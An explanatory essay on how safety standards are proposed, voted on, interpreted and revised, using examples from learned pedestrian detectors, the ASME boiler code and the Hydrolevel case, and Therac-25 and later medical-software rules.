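# How safety standards for autonomous and learned systems are triggered, written, interpreted and kept current

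## What a safety standard is, and why learned systems are hard to write one for

A safety standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets out requirements or guidance for making a product safe, or for judging whether it is. Standards exist for sprinklers, wiring, boilers, cranes, medical devices, aircraft and cars. The organisations that publish them, called standards bodies, include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in Geneva, CEN in Europe, and UL, SAE and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) in the United States. A standard is binding only when a law or a contract requires people to follow it.

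More recently these bodies have turned to autonomous systems, which act without a person directing each step, and to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. Many products combine learned and conventional parts. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a paper on requirements for machine learning, describes an automatic braking system with one of each. The pedestrian detector, a model trained on images, uses camera data to report whether a person is in view and with what confidence. The braking controller, which is conventional software, applies the brakes when the detector reports a person within a set distance. Engineers have known for decades how to write safety requirements for the controller, but writing them for the detector is much harder.

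### Standards, regulations and company policies

A regulation has legal force, so a carmaker that ignores it may lose the right to sell the car. A standard records an agreement among interested parties, and a carmaker may ignore it unless something else requires it to comply. A company's own policy, such as a rule that no new detector ships before 10,000 kilometres of test driving, binds only that company, which can change it whenever it likes.

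The most direct way for law to take up a standard is to copy it. ASME's general counsel, Delli Venneri (2026), told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in *Written Testimony of John Delli Venneri* that some bodies draft codes in the form of laws and hope governments will adopt them word for word. More often, a regulation cites the standard by name and makes it binding without reprinting it, which US lawyers call incorporation by reference. Pauley (2026), who heads the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), publisher of the US National Electrical Code, put the number of references to privately developed standards in the US Code of Federal Regulations at more than 23,000 in *Statement of Jim Pauley*. A 1995 statute requires federal agencies to use privately developed standards unless doing so would be impractical or unlawful.

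The remaining way is for the regulation to state a goal and for the authorities to treat compliance with a named standard as evidence that the maker has met it. The European Union's harmonised standards work like this, through a legal presumption of compliance. A maker may meet the goal by other means, but then has to prove it without that presumption.

The choice affects how quickly a better standard reaches the law. If a legislature has copied the text, or a regulation cites a dated edition, the old wording stays in force until the government acts, even if the committee has since published a new edition. Citation can also limit who can read the binding text, because standards bodies sell their documents. According to IPWatchdog's *As ‘Pro Codes Act’ is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats to Standards* (2026), four US senators reintroduced a bill in March 2026 under which standards cited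 in law would keep their copyright as long as the public could read them free online. NFPA's Pauley supported the bill, and NFPA already lets people read its standards for free. ASME's Delli Venneri opposed it because ASME cannot stop a local official from citing one of its standards, and would then have to publish the work free or lose the copyright. Both organisations pay for new standards by selling and licensing existing ones.

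### From proposal to publication

*Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the life cycle of an international standard. On 5 October 2026, it became the first single set of procedures for both organisations. Each country's national body can register for a committee either as a participating member, which must vote, or as an observer.

| Stage | Document | What happens | Time allowed | Condition for moving on |
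|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | The committee studies an idea that may not be ripe | 24 months | A formal proposal |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair so decides | Two-thirds of those voting in favour, and at least four or five members (depending on committee size) offering experts |
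| Preparatory | Working draft | A working group of experts writes the text | No separate limit | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft | Consensus, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
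| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies vote on a text now closed to technical change | 6 weeks | Same as at enquiry |
| Publication | International Standard | The central office corrects errors and publishes | 6 weeks | None |

The two voting conditions at enquiry protect countries outside the committee. Suppose that 30 participating members and 10 other countries vote on a draft standard for automatic braking. Twenty-one of the 30 members vote yes, which meets the two-thirds requirement. If the other nine members and two of the 10 other countries vote no, the draft still fails, because 11 no votes out of 40 is more than a quarter. Abstentions and no votes without technical comments are not counted.

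Some projects move faster, because a chair may skip the committee stage and a draft that passes enquiry with no technical changes goes straight to publication. A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, unless the central office grants its one extension of up to a year. A committee can instead publish a Technical Specification if the subject is still in development, or a Publicly Available Specification, which requires only a simple majority and lasts at most six years, if the market need is urgent.

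The public takes part in the enquiry only indirectly, through national bodies that are each responsible for gathering views in their own country. In the United States, outsiders can comment on drafts directly. The American National Standards Institute accredits standards bodies there, and ANSI (2025) requires them to announce drafts for public comment and to tell each objector in writing how they handled the objection and why.

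### Consensus, and the people who reach it

ISO and IEC rules define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on a matter of substance from any important group among those affected. The process must also try to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus need not mean unanimity. The committee's leadership alone decides whether an objection comes from an important enough group to count as sustained opposition. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it but need not succeed, and the objector's remaining remedy is an appeal.

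ANSI defines consensus as substantial agreement among "directly and materially interested parties", which requires more than a simple majority but not unanimity. For example, a vote is sufficient if most of the voting body takes part and two-thirds of those voting, not counting abstentions, approve. The body voting on a safety standard is usually considered balanced if no interest group, such as producers or users, holds more than a third of the seats. These details come from the January 2025 edition of ANSI's requirements. The Acoustical Society of America's *Accredited Standards Committee Operating Procedures* (2026) follows the newer March 2026 edition.

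Both definitions describe the participants' opinions. A standard can meet either one and still contain a test that misses the main danger, if none of the participants knew of the danger or enough of them found the known remedy too expensive.

National bodies appoint most of the experts in an ISO working group, but the experts act in a personal capacity, not as delegates. Non-profit organisations with liaison status can comment on drafts or send people to the working group, but cannot vote. NFPA has more than 250 technical committees, with thousands of volunteers from industry, government, universities and the public.

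Dues from national bodies fund most of the work of the Geneva offices. NFPA pays for staff and meetings but does not pay its volunteers. An employer or another sponsor therefore usually pays an expert's salary and travel, which is why ANSI classifies committee members by the business interests of whoever employs or sponsors them. Pauley argued that NFPA's income from sales keeps it independent of the industries it writes for. That is a fair point about the organisation, but it does not apply to a volunteer whose wages a manufacturer pays. The limit on seats has to guard against that influence, and ANSI's rules do not require a test for dominance by one group unless an interested party complains in writing.

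### Review and official interpretation

A published standard needs regular review to stay current. ISO has reviewed each of its standards at least every five years, and CEN's *Review of European Standards* sets the same interval for European ones. ISO will loosen its rule on 1 May 2027. From then, according to Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, each document will carry a "stability date", the end of the period in which users can expect it to stay unchanged. That date can be at most five years away for a first edition, but each time a committee confirms the document, it can set a new date up to 12 years ahead. The committee can still revise the document earlier, but when a technology changes every few months, a 12-year horizon relies heavily on the committee to notice that a revision is needed. Under ANSI's stricter rules, a standard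 on the ordinary schedule comes up for review within five years and loses its status after ten if the developer has neither revised nor reaffirmed it.

Between revisions, people disagree about what a standard's words mean. For example, if a standard requires a car maker to test its detector with "a pedestrian", the maker may not know whether a person in a wheelchair counts. It can ask the standards body, and an official reply is the oldest form of interpretation. Under ANSI rules, only the body that maintains the standard, not ANSI itself, may give one.

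ISO and IEC now have a common procedure called a clarification, which replaces the IEC's former interpretation sheets. The responsible group answers within four weeks of accepting a request, and the answer goes on the ISO or IEC website. A car maker has to submit its request through a national body, a liaison organisation or a firm that does conformity assessment (checking products against requirements). A clarification cannot add or change a requirement, so if the wheelchair question reveals a real gap, the committee has to amend the standard through the full procedure. The separate procedure for corrections covers mistakes and ambiguities that could lead to unsafe use, but not information that is merely out of date.

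Guidance documents explain requirements in more detail. An ISO Technical Report, for example, can give the reasons behind a requirement but cannot contain requirements of its own. Regulators also publish guidance, and some answer individual makers by letter. These letters interpret the regulation, and the committee that wrote the standard has no control over them. Once a regulation cites a standard, the committee and the regulator can both officially interpret the same sentence, and a court can overrule either if the dispute reaches it.

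### Prescriptive and goal-based requirements

How the committee writes a requirement determines how much room it leaves for interpretation. A prescriptive requirement fixes a design feature or a test with a pass mark. For the braking system, it might read: "From 40 km/h in daylight, the car shall stop before an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in nine runs out of ten." Two laboratories should reach the same verdict. But a maker can pass with a detector that recognises the dummy very well, even if it is rather poor at recognising children in the rain.

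A goal-based requirement specifies the outcome and lets the maker choose the method, for example: "The maker shall show that the risk of the car striking a pedestrian is acceptably low wherever the system is meant to operate." This covers children and rain, and it does not go out of date when a new kind of camera appears. But someone must then decide what "acceptably low" means and whether the maker has shown it.

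Two more concepts help make such a goal workable. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which an automated system is meant to work. For the braking system, it might be dry city streets by day, at up to 50 km/h. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment.

### Where the trace breaks

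In classical safety engineering, engineers list the hazards, derive a requirement from each, assign each requirement to a part, and test the part against it. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for the electronics of road vehicles, follows this pattern. Under it, a manufacturer must show that the delivered car satisfies every safety requirement (Borg, Englund and Durán, 2017, in *Grand Challenges of Traceability*).

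In the braking example, the hazard is that the car hits a person, so the car is required to brake for any pedestrian within a certain distance. The controller must apply a given force when the detector reports a person closer than a given number of metres. An inspector can find the lines of code that do this and test them at the boundary values. The detector must report every pedestrian, but an inspector can't trace that requirement to particular lines of code. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) attributes the problem to the standard's assumption that engineers can fully specify each component's behaviour and check each step of the design against the specification. The paper's example is recognising a pedestrian, for which nobody has written a specification. Developers use a large set of labelled pictures instead, and the trace ends in a network of numerical weights, none of which corresponds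 to "child" or "umbrella".

Older standards offered little help with learned systems. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) reports that IEC 61508, the parent of ISO 26262, recommends against artificial intelligence algorithms in safety-related systems. ISO 26262 does let a maker that omits a required document argue that it was unnecessary. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) concludes that some of ISO 26262's process requirements cannot apply to learned software.

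*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposes that engineers write the strongest partial specification they can and add requirements for the training and test data. For example, a partial specification might state that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, so that the system can discard taller "people" as false alarms. This helps prevent needless braking, but not the more dangerous error of failing to detect a person. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* suggests running two detectors with different models and training data and treating disagreement as a warning. This catches a missed person only if the other detector doesn't miss them too.

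The second difficulty is that a learned system can fail on inputs nobody thought to list. *From Failure to Alignment* names pedestrian size, clothing, lighting and weather as variations that can lead the braking system to violate its safety requirements. Ten values for each would make 10,000 combinations, without counting any factor missing from the list. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) proposes attaching to each performance requirement a description of the conditions in which it must hold, including a degraded camera. Testers can then check the detector under one set of conditions at a time. This method reveals gaps among the listed conditions, but it cannot identify conditions missing from the list.

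A pass mark for a detector's performance on single images does not translate directly into a risk of collision. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one image out of 100, and the car has ten images in which to react. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing all ten would be one in 10²⁰. But ten images from the same second show the same person in the same dark coat, and whatever caused the first miss will probably cause the rest, so the real figure could be close to one in 100. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) points to a gap in earlier work on deriving a learned component's requirements from the safety objectives of the whole system.

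Retraining casts doubt on the evidence the maker has already gathered. When an engineer corrects a fault in the controller, a reviewer can read the changed lines and work out which tests to repeat. But when the maker retrains the detector to recognize people in dark coats, weights can change throughout the network, and the new version may do worse on cyclists or children for reasons no one can find by inspecting the model. Repeating every test after every retraining is the cautious choice, though it delays fixes for known faults in cars already on the road.

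## Steam boilers and the ASME code

Steam boilers were an easier problem for engineers than pedestrian detectors are, because a boiler contains nothing learned from data and by 1905 its makers understood most of the ways it could fail. Even so, the accident that led to the American boiler code happened to a boiler that had passed its inspections.

### The Grover explosion and the first code

Just before eight in the morning on 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at R. B. Grover & Company's shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The blast brought down the part of the factory where about 200 people were working, and the wreckage caught fire. The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905) reports 58 dead and 117 injured. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors (2005) gives the same number of deaths but 150 injured.

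The Locomotive was the magazine of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which had inspected the boiler on 28 December 1904 and found no defects. The factory did not fire it again until 19 March, and it exploded the next morning. The article attributes the explosion to a crack in a lap seam, a riveted joint between overlapping edges of the boiler plate. Such a crack starts on the hidden faces between the overlapping edges and can weaken a long stretch of the seam before it reaches a surface that an inspector can see.

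Although an insurer had an obvious interest in blaming a crack that nobody could have found, five boiler experts, two of them state inspectors, told the inquest that lap seams were liable to these cracks and that no known test would reveal them. According to the National Board's centenary account, the boiler overheated. Low water is the usual cause of overheating, but the physical evidence counts against it here. Massachusetts law already required a plug that melts when the water falls too low, and this boiler's plug had not melted. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and put the moral blame on whoever had devised the lap-seam boiler.

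More than 2,000 boilers had exploded in the United States during the 1880s. ASME had published some guidelines, but manufacturers and railway managers opposed binding rules. The Brockton deaths, and another factory explosion in Massachusetts the following year, weakened that opposition. After two years of legislative work, Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907 to regulate how boilers were made, repaired and maintained.

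A maker who sold boilers in several states could now face different rules in each. In 1911 ASME appointed a committee under John A. Stevens to write a uniform code, and ASME issued the code in 1914 and published it in 1915. States and cities then had to adopt it themselves. In December 1919 Ohio's chief inspector met his counterparts from elsewhere to plan what became the National Board. By 1984, according to Texas A&M University's *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*, 46 states and all ten Canadian provinces had made the code law.

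### Why fixed numbers worked

The central rule for a boiler shell follows from simple physics. Take a ring of the shell one inch long. Steam at a pressure of P pounds per square inch (psi) pushes the two halves of the ring apart with a force of P × 2R, where R is the inside radius in inches. Two walls, each t inches thick, hold the halves together. Let S be the stress that the designer may allow in the metal, and let E be the joint efficiency, meaning the strength of the seam as a fraction of the strength of solid plate. The walls can then safely resist a force of 2 × S × t × E. Setting the two forces equal gives the highest pressure allowed:

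P = (S × t × E) / R

The first code set S at no more than a fifth of the stress at which the plate would tear, which gave a safety factor of five. The Grover boiler had a radius of 36 inches and plates 3/8 of an inch thick. If its plate would tear at 55,000 psi and its double-riveted lap seam had an efficiency of 0.70, both typical figures for the period, then S is 11,000 psi and the formula allows a pressure of 11,000 × 0.375 × 0.70 / 36, or about 80 psi. Plates 0.47 inches thick, or the original plates with a seam efficiency of 0.88, would allow 100 psi.

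Two engineers with the same drawing will get the same answer, and an inspector can check it with a ruler and the steelmaker's stamp. A tester can also pressure-test the finished boiler by filling it with water and pumping the pressure above the working level. Water stores far less energy than steam, so a break releases less. The Grover boiler passed such a test at 150 psi in 1891.

That test showed the boiler was sound in 1891. With a safety factor of five, the seam had to lose about four-fifths of its strength before it would burst at 80 psi, and a crack had 14 years to weaken it that much. The formula has no term for a hidden crack, so the code restricted the design instead. It required large shells like Grover's to have butt joints, in which the plate edges meet without overlapping and riveted straps cover the join on both sides.

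Some people still think the lap seam was the wrong feature to blame. Jim Templin, a steam enthusiast commenting on the article on a railway preservation forum in 2010, argued that the cracks came from punching the rivet holes, which hardens the surrounding metal, and that thousands of lap-seam boilers ran safely. On this view, inspectors favoured butt joints because they could see the type of joint but not how a maker had formed the holes. Templin gives no failure rates comparing punched holes with holes formed in other ways. If the argument is right, the rule still worked, because it used a visible feature to screen out bad workmanship that inspectors could not see.

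Boilers explode in few ways, mainly because the pressure rises too high, the water falls too low, or the metal corrodes or cracks. A committee can set a requirement to prevent each, such as a safety valve for excess pressure and an automatic fuel cutoff for low water. Someone other than the manufacturer must then check that boilers meet these requirements. In the United States that person is often an insurance company's inspector, who must pass an examination and whose employer pays if the boiler explodes. The committee's task would have been much harder if repairing one seam could weaken another elsewhere in the shell, as retraining a pedestrian detector to correct one error can introduce others.

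### Whether explosions fell

Boiler explosions became far rarer during the twentieth century. The United States had a little over 100,000 steam-heating boilers in 1890 and 2,000 boiler explosions in the preceding decade, or roughly one explosion a year for every 500 boilers. The National Board registered 153,400 new boilers in the year to June 2005. At the old rate, those boilers alone would produce about 300 explosions a year, too many to go unnoticed. The comparison is rough because nearly three-quarters of the new boilers were in the smallest size class and the 1890 figure may leave out boilers that drove machinery.

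How much the code contributed to the fall in explosions is much less certain. Explosions continued after state rules took effect. In December 1910, a second-hand locomotive boiler with a faulty pressure gauge killed 17 people at an ice company in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, after a state inspector had permitted it to run at 70 psi. Over the following decades, welded seams replaced riveted ones, steel improved, and automatic controls took over work that tired men had done by hand. Electric motors also replaced many factory steam engines. The code brought some of these changes to boilers, but others would have happened without it, and explosion counts cannot separate their effects.

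South Carolina is hard to use as a comparison, even though it had no boiler law until 2005, when it was the only state without one. Because it had no law, nobody had to report accidents, and the National Board found almost no statistics for the state. Its factories had probably also bought many boilers built to the ASME code, because manufacturers followed the code for customers elsewhere.

In the same state, legislators introduced 20 safety bills over 30 years, and commercial users of pressure equipment helped to block them. The bill that passed removed the users' main objection by leaving out pressure vessels, the tanks that hold gas or liquid under pressure without a fire beneath them. While the legislature was considering the bill, an explosion in Columbia killed a boiler operator, Tommy Jarvis, and his family pressed for the bill to pass. The governor let it become law without signing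 it.

### New editions and old laws

ASME now publishes a new edition of the code every two years. If a state's law names the 2021 edition, a boiler built to a rule that first appeared in 2025 may be illegal there until the state updates its law. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise lists in its regulations the editions it accepts for nuclear plants. The delay between publication and adoption gives the regulator time to examine each change and reject any it dislikes.

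South Carolina avoided the delay with a law that accepts compliance with the "most recent edition" of the code as proof that a new boiler meets national engineering standards. The drawback is that a private committee can change what the state accepts without a vote by the state's legislators. New editions do not automatically apply to old boilers, which keep the maximum pressure set by the edition they were built under unless the state agrees to a new rating.

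Two years can be a long wait for a manufacturer with a new alloy, so ASME also issues code cases, which permit alternatives to the existing rules under stated conditions. ASME's *Standards Inquiries, Interpretations and Cases* (2024), a training course for committee members, explains that a case can bring in an urgent revision early or let engineers gain experience with a new material before the committee adds it to the code. The committee and its supervisory board must both approve the case, and the public can comment, but ANSI approval is not required. The course warns users not to rely on a case unless the buyer or the local authorities accept it, so a case shortens ASME's part of the delay but not the state's.

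According to ASME's *Contact Committees*, errata correct text that ASME printed wrongly and apply from the day ASME posts them, while editorial corrections wait for the next edition.

### The Hydrolevel case

ASME also answers written questions about what the code means. In 1971 it received thousands of them a year, and a single volunteer could draft a reply. One such reply helped ruin a company and led to a Supreme Court judgment against ASME.

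The question concerned the rule on low-water fuel cutoffs. A heating boiler has a glass gauge that shows the water level, and the code required a device that would stop the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the glass. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. A newcomer, Hydrolevel, sold an electronic probe, and some models waited briefly before cutting off the fuel so that bubbles and surges would not keep switching the burner off and on. In 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, from McDonnell & Miller.

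The rule did not prohibit a delay in itself. For example, if the water can fall a tenth of an inch per second and the device waits ten seconds, an installer can mount the probe an inch above the bottom of the glass and the fuel will still stop in time.

Eugene Mitchell, McDonnell & Miller's vice president for sales, thought an official interpretation against delays would protect the company's business. His colleague John James was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee on heating boilers and had played a leading part in writing the rule. In early April 1971, they had dinner at the Drake Hotel in Chicago with the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who agreed with their reading. Hardin was also a vice president of Hartford Steam Boiler, the company that had inspected the Grover boiler. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (Hoke, 2011) reports that Hartford's owner bought McDonnell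 & Miller shortly afterwards.

James drafted a letter to ASME that did not mention Hydrolevel, and Hardin suggested changes. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. ASME's committee secretary, who knew nothing of the dinner, forwarded the letter to Hardin, who chaired the responsible subcommittee and answered it himself. ASME's procedures let him do so without consulting the subcommittee as long as he called the reply unofficial. The reply, dated 29 April, warned that a cutoff with a time delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. It went out on ASME letterhead over a staff member's signature, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed it to customers as evidence that Hydrolevel's device violated the code.

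Hydrolevel learned of the letter in early 1972 from a former customer and asked ASME for a correction. By then James had succeeded Hardin as chairman. He stayed out of the subcommittee's discussion but then helped draft a critical part of its answer. The reply of 9 June said that a delay was acceptable if the fuel still stopped before the water reached the bottom of the glass. Many customers still believed the device was illegal, and Hydrolevel eventually went bankrupt.

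James's part in the letter came out at a US Senate subcommittee hearing, and in 1975 Hydrolevel sued both companies and ASME under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Hartford settled for $75,000. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 by Hoke's account and $750,000 by Texas A&M University's. Hoke's figure fits better with the $800,000 that the trial judge later deducted for the two settlements. ASME refused to settle, arguing that it had gained nothing and should not be liable for volunteers who had acted for their own employers.

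The jury found against ASME in 1979 and set damages at $3.3 million. The judge subtracted the settlements and tripled the rest, as antitrust law requires, to reach $7.5 million. On 17 May 1982, the Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability by six votes to three. The majority relied on apparent authority, the principle that an organisation is liable for what its agents do with powers it appears to have given them. Customers had believed Hardin's letter because it came from ASME. Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, called the society "in reality an extra-governmental agency" whose interpretations could determine whether a business succeeded or failed. The three dissenters objected to imposing triple damages on a non-profit body that had neither approved the scheme nor profited from it. A second trial on damages ended in a verdict of $1.1 million, tripled to $3.3 million. ASME settled for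 $4.75 million while lawyers' fees were still in dispute.

The majority's reasoning placed liability on ASME, the only party that could change the procedure, and ASME did change it. ASME now required at least five people, instead of two, to review an interpretation before release. It began to publish replies that it had previously sent only to the person asking, and its letters told readers that they could appeal. Staff and committee members had to sign a pledge to follow rules on conflicts of interest. Every two years, each committee had to review its work, including whether it had served the public.

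Under the 2024 procedures, anyone may submit a question. ASME staff or the committee rewrite it if necessary so that it can be answered yes or no. The full committee or a subcommittee can approve the reply if two-thirds raise no objection and those members make up more than half of its total membership. The chair can instead appoint a group of at least five people, in which no interest has a majority, to approve the reply unanimously. The reply may not add a requirement to the code. If the code's wording is wrong or contradictory, the committee can state what it intended, but only after approving a matching revision. ASME publishes the answer in a public database, where a company in Hydrolevel's position could find it without help from a former customer.

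ASME's *Legal Implications of Standards and Certification Activities* (2017) sets out rules for volunteers with divided loyalties. Volunteers who know that another loyalty controls their judgement must withdraw from the decision. Those who believe they can judge fairly, but whose position might look doubtful, must disclose it or refer the matter to a higher level. If they disclose it to the committee, they can take part only if three-quarters of its members agree in a secret ballot. Working for a manufacturer is not in itself a conflict when ASME chose the person to represent manufacturers, since removing such members would upset the committee's balance.

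These rules would have stopped Hardin from replying alone. They might not have exposed the dinner at the Drake, because they rely largely on volunteers to report their own conflicts. ASME also refuses to approve or reject particular products, so its committees answer questions about the wording of the code. A manufacturer can still word such a question with a rival's device in mind, and the committee may not know whose product the answer will affect.

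## Medical devices, from the Therac-25 overdoses to pre-approved software changes

The boiler code relied partly on devices that worked even if no one was paying attention, such as the safety valve and the low-water fuel cutoff. Radiotherapy machines once had similar safeguards called interlocks, which were circuits and mechanical locks that kept the beam off if something was out of place. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) left many of these out of the Therac-25, which went on sale in 1982, and relied on software instead.

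Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died as a result. AECL had installed only 11 of the machines. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government files and traced three of the overdoses to two programming errors. The causes of the other three remain uncertain.

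### The race condition and the counter

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a metal target, which produced X-rays, and a filter evened them out. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. The main danger was that the strong beam would reach a patient with no target or filter in the way.

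This happened twice at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. In March, the operator typed "x" for X-rays, saw that the prescription was for electrons, moved the cursor up and changed the letter to "e". The software had already started setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. Because of a programming error, it checked for edits only at the start of that time instead of throughout. The operator finished editing within the eight seconds, so one part of the program kept the beam settings for X-rays while another moved the turntable to the electron position. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time.

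The screen showed an electron treatment. When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It displayed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors. The operator was used to harmless stoppages and pressed the key to proceed, which turned the beam on again. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against a prescribed 180. The patient died five months later. A second Tyler patient, overdosed in April, died within three weeks. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out with the operator that it depended on fast typing.

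The other error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. Before each treatment, the software repeated a set-up routine several hundred times while it waited for the machine to be ready. Each repetition added one to a counter, and any value other than zero triggered a check of the turntable. The counter was a single byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so every 256th repetition returned it to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button at one of those moments, while the turntable still had a positioning mirror in the beam's path instead of the target. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

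### Why fixing one bug was not enough

AECL had already announced one repair that probably missed the cause. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. It never reproduced the failure, but it modified the machines and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a Yakima patient developed burns that December, the hospital's staff ruled out an overdose partly because of that figure.

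Correcting the Tyler error would not have removed the Yakima one, which was in a different part of the program. But the changes AECL planned after Tyler also included a circuit to shut off the beam independently of the software. Hospitals had not yet received these changes when the second Yakima overdose occurred. An AECL manager later said the changes would have prevented it.

The older Therac-20 provides the best evidence that the Therac-25's missing interlocks mattered more than any single bug. Both machines' software contained the same race condition. When new students at the University of Chicago made typing mistakes, the bug repeatedly blew the Therac-20's fuses but injured nobody, because independent circuits stopped the beam from turning on.

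AECL had left such protection out of the Therac-25 because it trusted the software. In a 1983 safety analysis, the company put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, apparently counting only hardware faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had required only a notification that the machine was substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

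In February 1987, the American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use. The final repair plan that July added the independent shut-off circuit, a separate turntable sensor and many software corrections. An FDA official wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every dangerous software error, but was confident that the new safeguards would prevent another catastrophe.

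### IEC 62304 and its safety classes

One programmer had written the Therac-25's software, with little documentation, and AECL had tested it mainly as part of the complete machine. Leveson and Turner called for documentation from the start, quality assurance, tests of individual modules and built-in records of errors. These requirements govern how a company develops software rather than what the software does. That approach suits software because no committee would have anticipated a fault triggered by correcting one letter within eight seconds.

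The IEC published its first standard for programmable medical equipment in 1996. IEC 62304 followed on 9 May 2006 (IEC, 2006). It covers the whole life of medical device software and sorts that software into three classes by the harm it could cause. It appeared almost 21 years after the first Therac-25 overdose, whereas ASME issued its boiler code nine years after the Brockton explosion.

| Class | What could happen if the software fails, despite safeguards outside it | What the maker must do |
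|---|---|---|
| A | No injury, or a risk low enough to accept | Plan the work, write requirements, test the complete software, control versions and investigate reported problems |
| B | An injury that is not serious | Everything in class A, plus design the software's architecture, test its units and how they fit together, and analyse how it could contribute to hazards |
| C | Death or serious injury | Everything in class B, plus write a detailed design for each unit and apply stricter acceptance criteria to its code |

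When choosing a class, the maker must assume that the software will fail. AECL's estimate of one in 100 billion would therefore have made no difference, and the Therac-25 would have been in class C. The Therac-20's software might have qualified for a lower class because independent circuits could stop the beam, so a maker that keeps its hardware interlocks may have less paperwork.

IEC 62304 also requires makers to investigate problem reports and look for trends. AECL had no system for this. After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked the company whether the machine could produce an unspread electron beam. Three days later, its engineers replied that the machine could not. The standard would have required them to do more, but a company can follow every clause and still release software with a race condition. Leveson and Turner warned that some companies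 think they have met their responsibility once they comply with a standard.

### A second edition, perhaps in 2029

IEC amended the standard in 2015 but has struggled to replace it. National bodies voted on one draft of a second edition in late 2019 (IEC, 2019) and on another in early 2021 (IEC, *Health software*, 2021). IEC withdrew the project around the end of 2021. In Jama Software's *Webinar Recap IEC 62304 Edition 2*, a member of the drafting committee blamed a lack of consensus among the main stakeholders.

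The current attempt would replace the three classes with two levels of rigour. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the lower level corresponds to class A and the upper to classes B and C. The first committee draft, in 2025, drew just under 1,500 comments, and the working group decided to prepare a second draft before going further. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device rules, expects publication in 2029 at the earliest. It also reports discussion of letting makers restore the distinction between B and C in their own development plans, which would keep much of the present system.

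The new edition may change little for learned software. The software vendor IntuitionLabs reports in its summary, *IEC 62304 Edition 2 Medical Software Changes*, that a working draft from July 2026 puts its advice on AI in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements. European standards writers want the edition to become a harmonised standard under medical device law, though devices that contain AI may also have to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

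### Approving a device that will change

IEC 62304 assumes that a maker releases a known version and then controls every change to it. One person requests the change and another approves it. Programmers identify the parts it affects, and testers check those parts and their connections to the rest. This worked reasonably well for the Yakima counter, which AECL corrected by setting it to a fixed value instead of adding to it.

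A maker can also number the versions of a learned system and keep the weights and training data for each. But, as with the pedestrian detector, the maker cannot easily work out what retraining has affected, and it cannot write a detailed design explaining what each part of the network contributes to a diagnosis. Some software updates itself during use, possibly differently at each hospital, so there may be no single version to test.

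The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A significant change normally requires a new submission. Makers of learned devices can therefore end up applying repeatedly, or leaving a known weakness in place to avoid the work. Vehicle authorities face a similar problem when a carmaker changes an automated car after approval.

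FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan as a solution in 2019, and Congress gave it a basis in law in December 2022. The maker submits the plan with the device, and FDA reviews them together. The maker can then make the planned changes without asking again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts of the plan, which FDA's August 2025 version keeps.

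The maker first describes the planned changes, which should be few and each specific enough to test. Examples include retraining on more scans of the same kind, accepting images from a new scanner, and improving results for a group of patients on whom there was previously little data. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same ones. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

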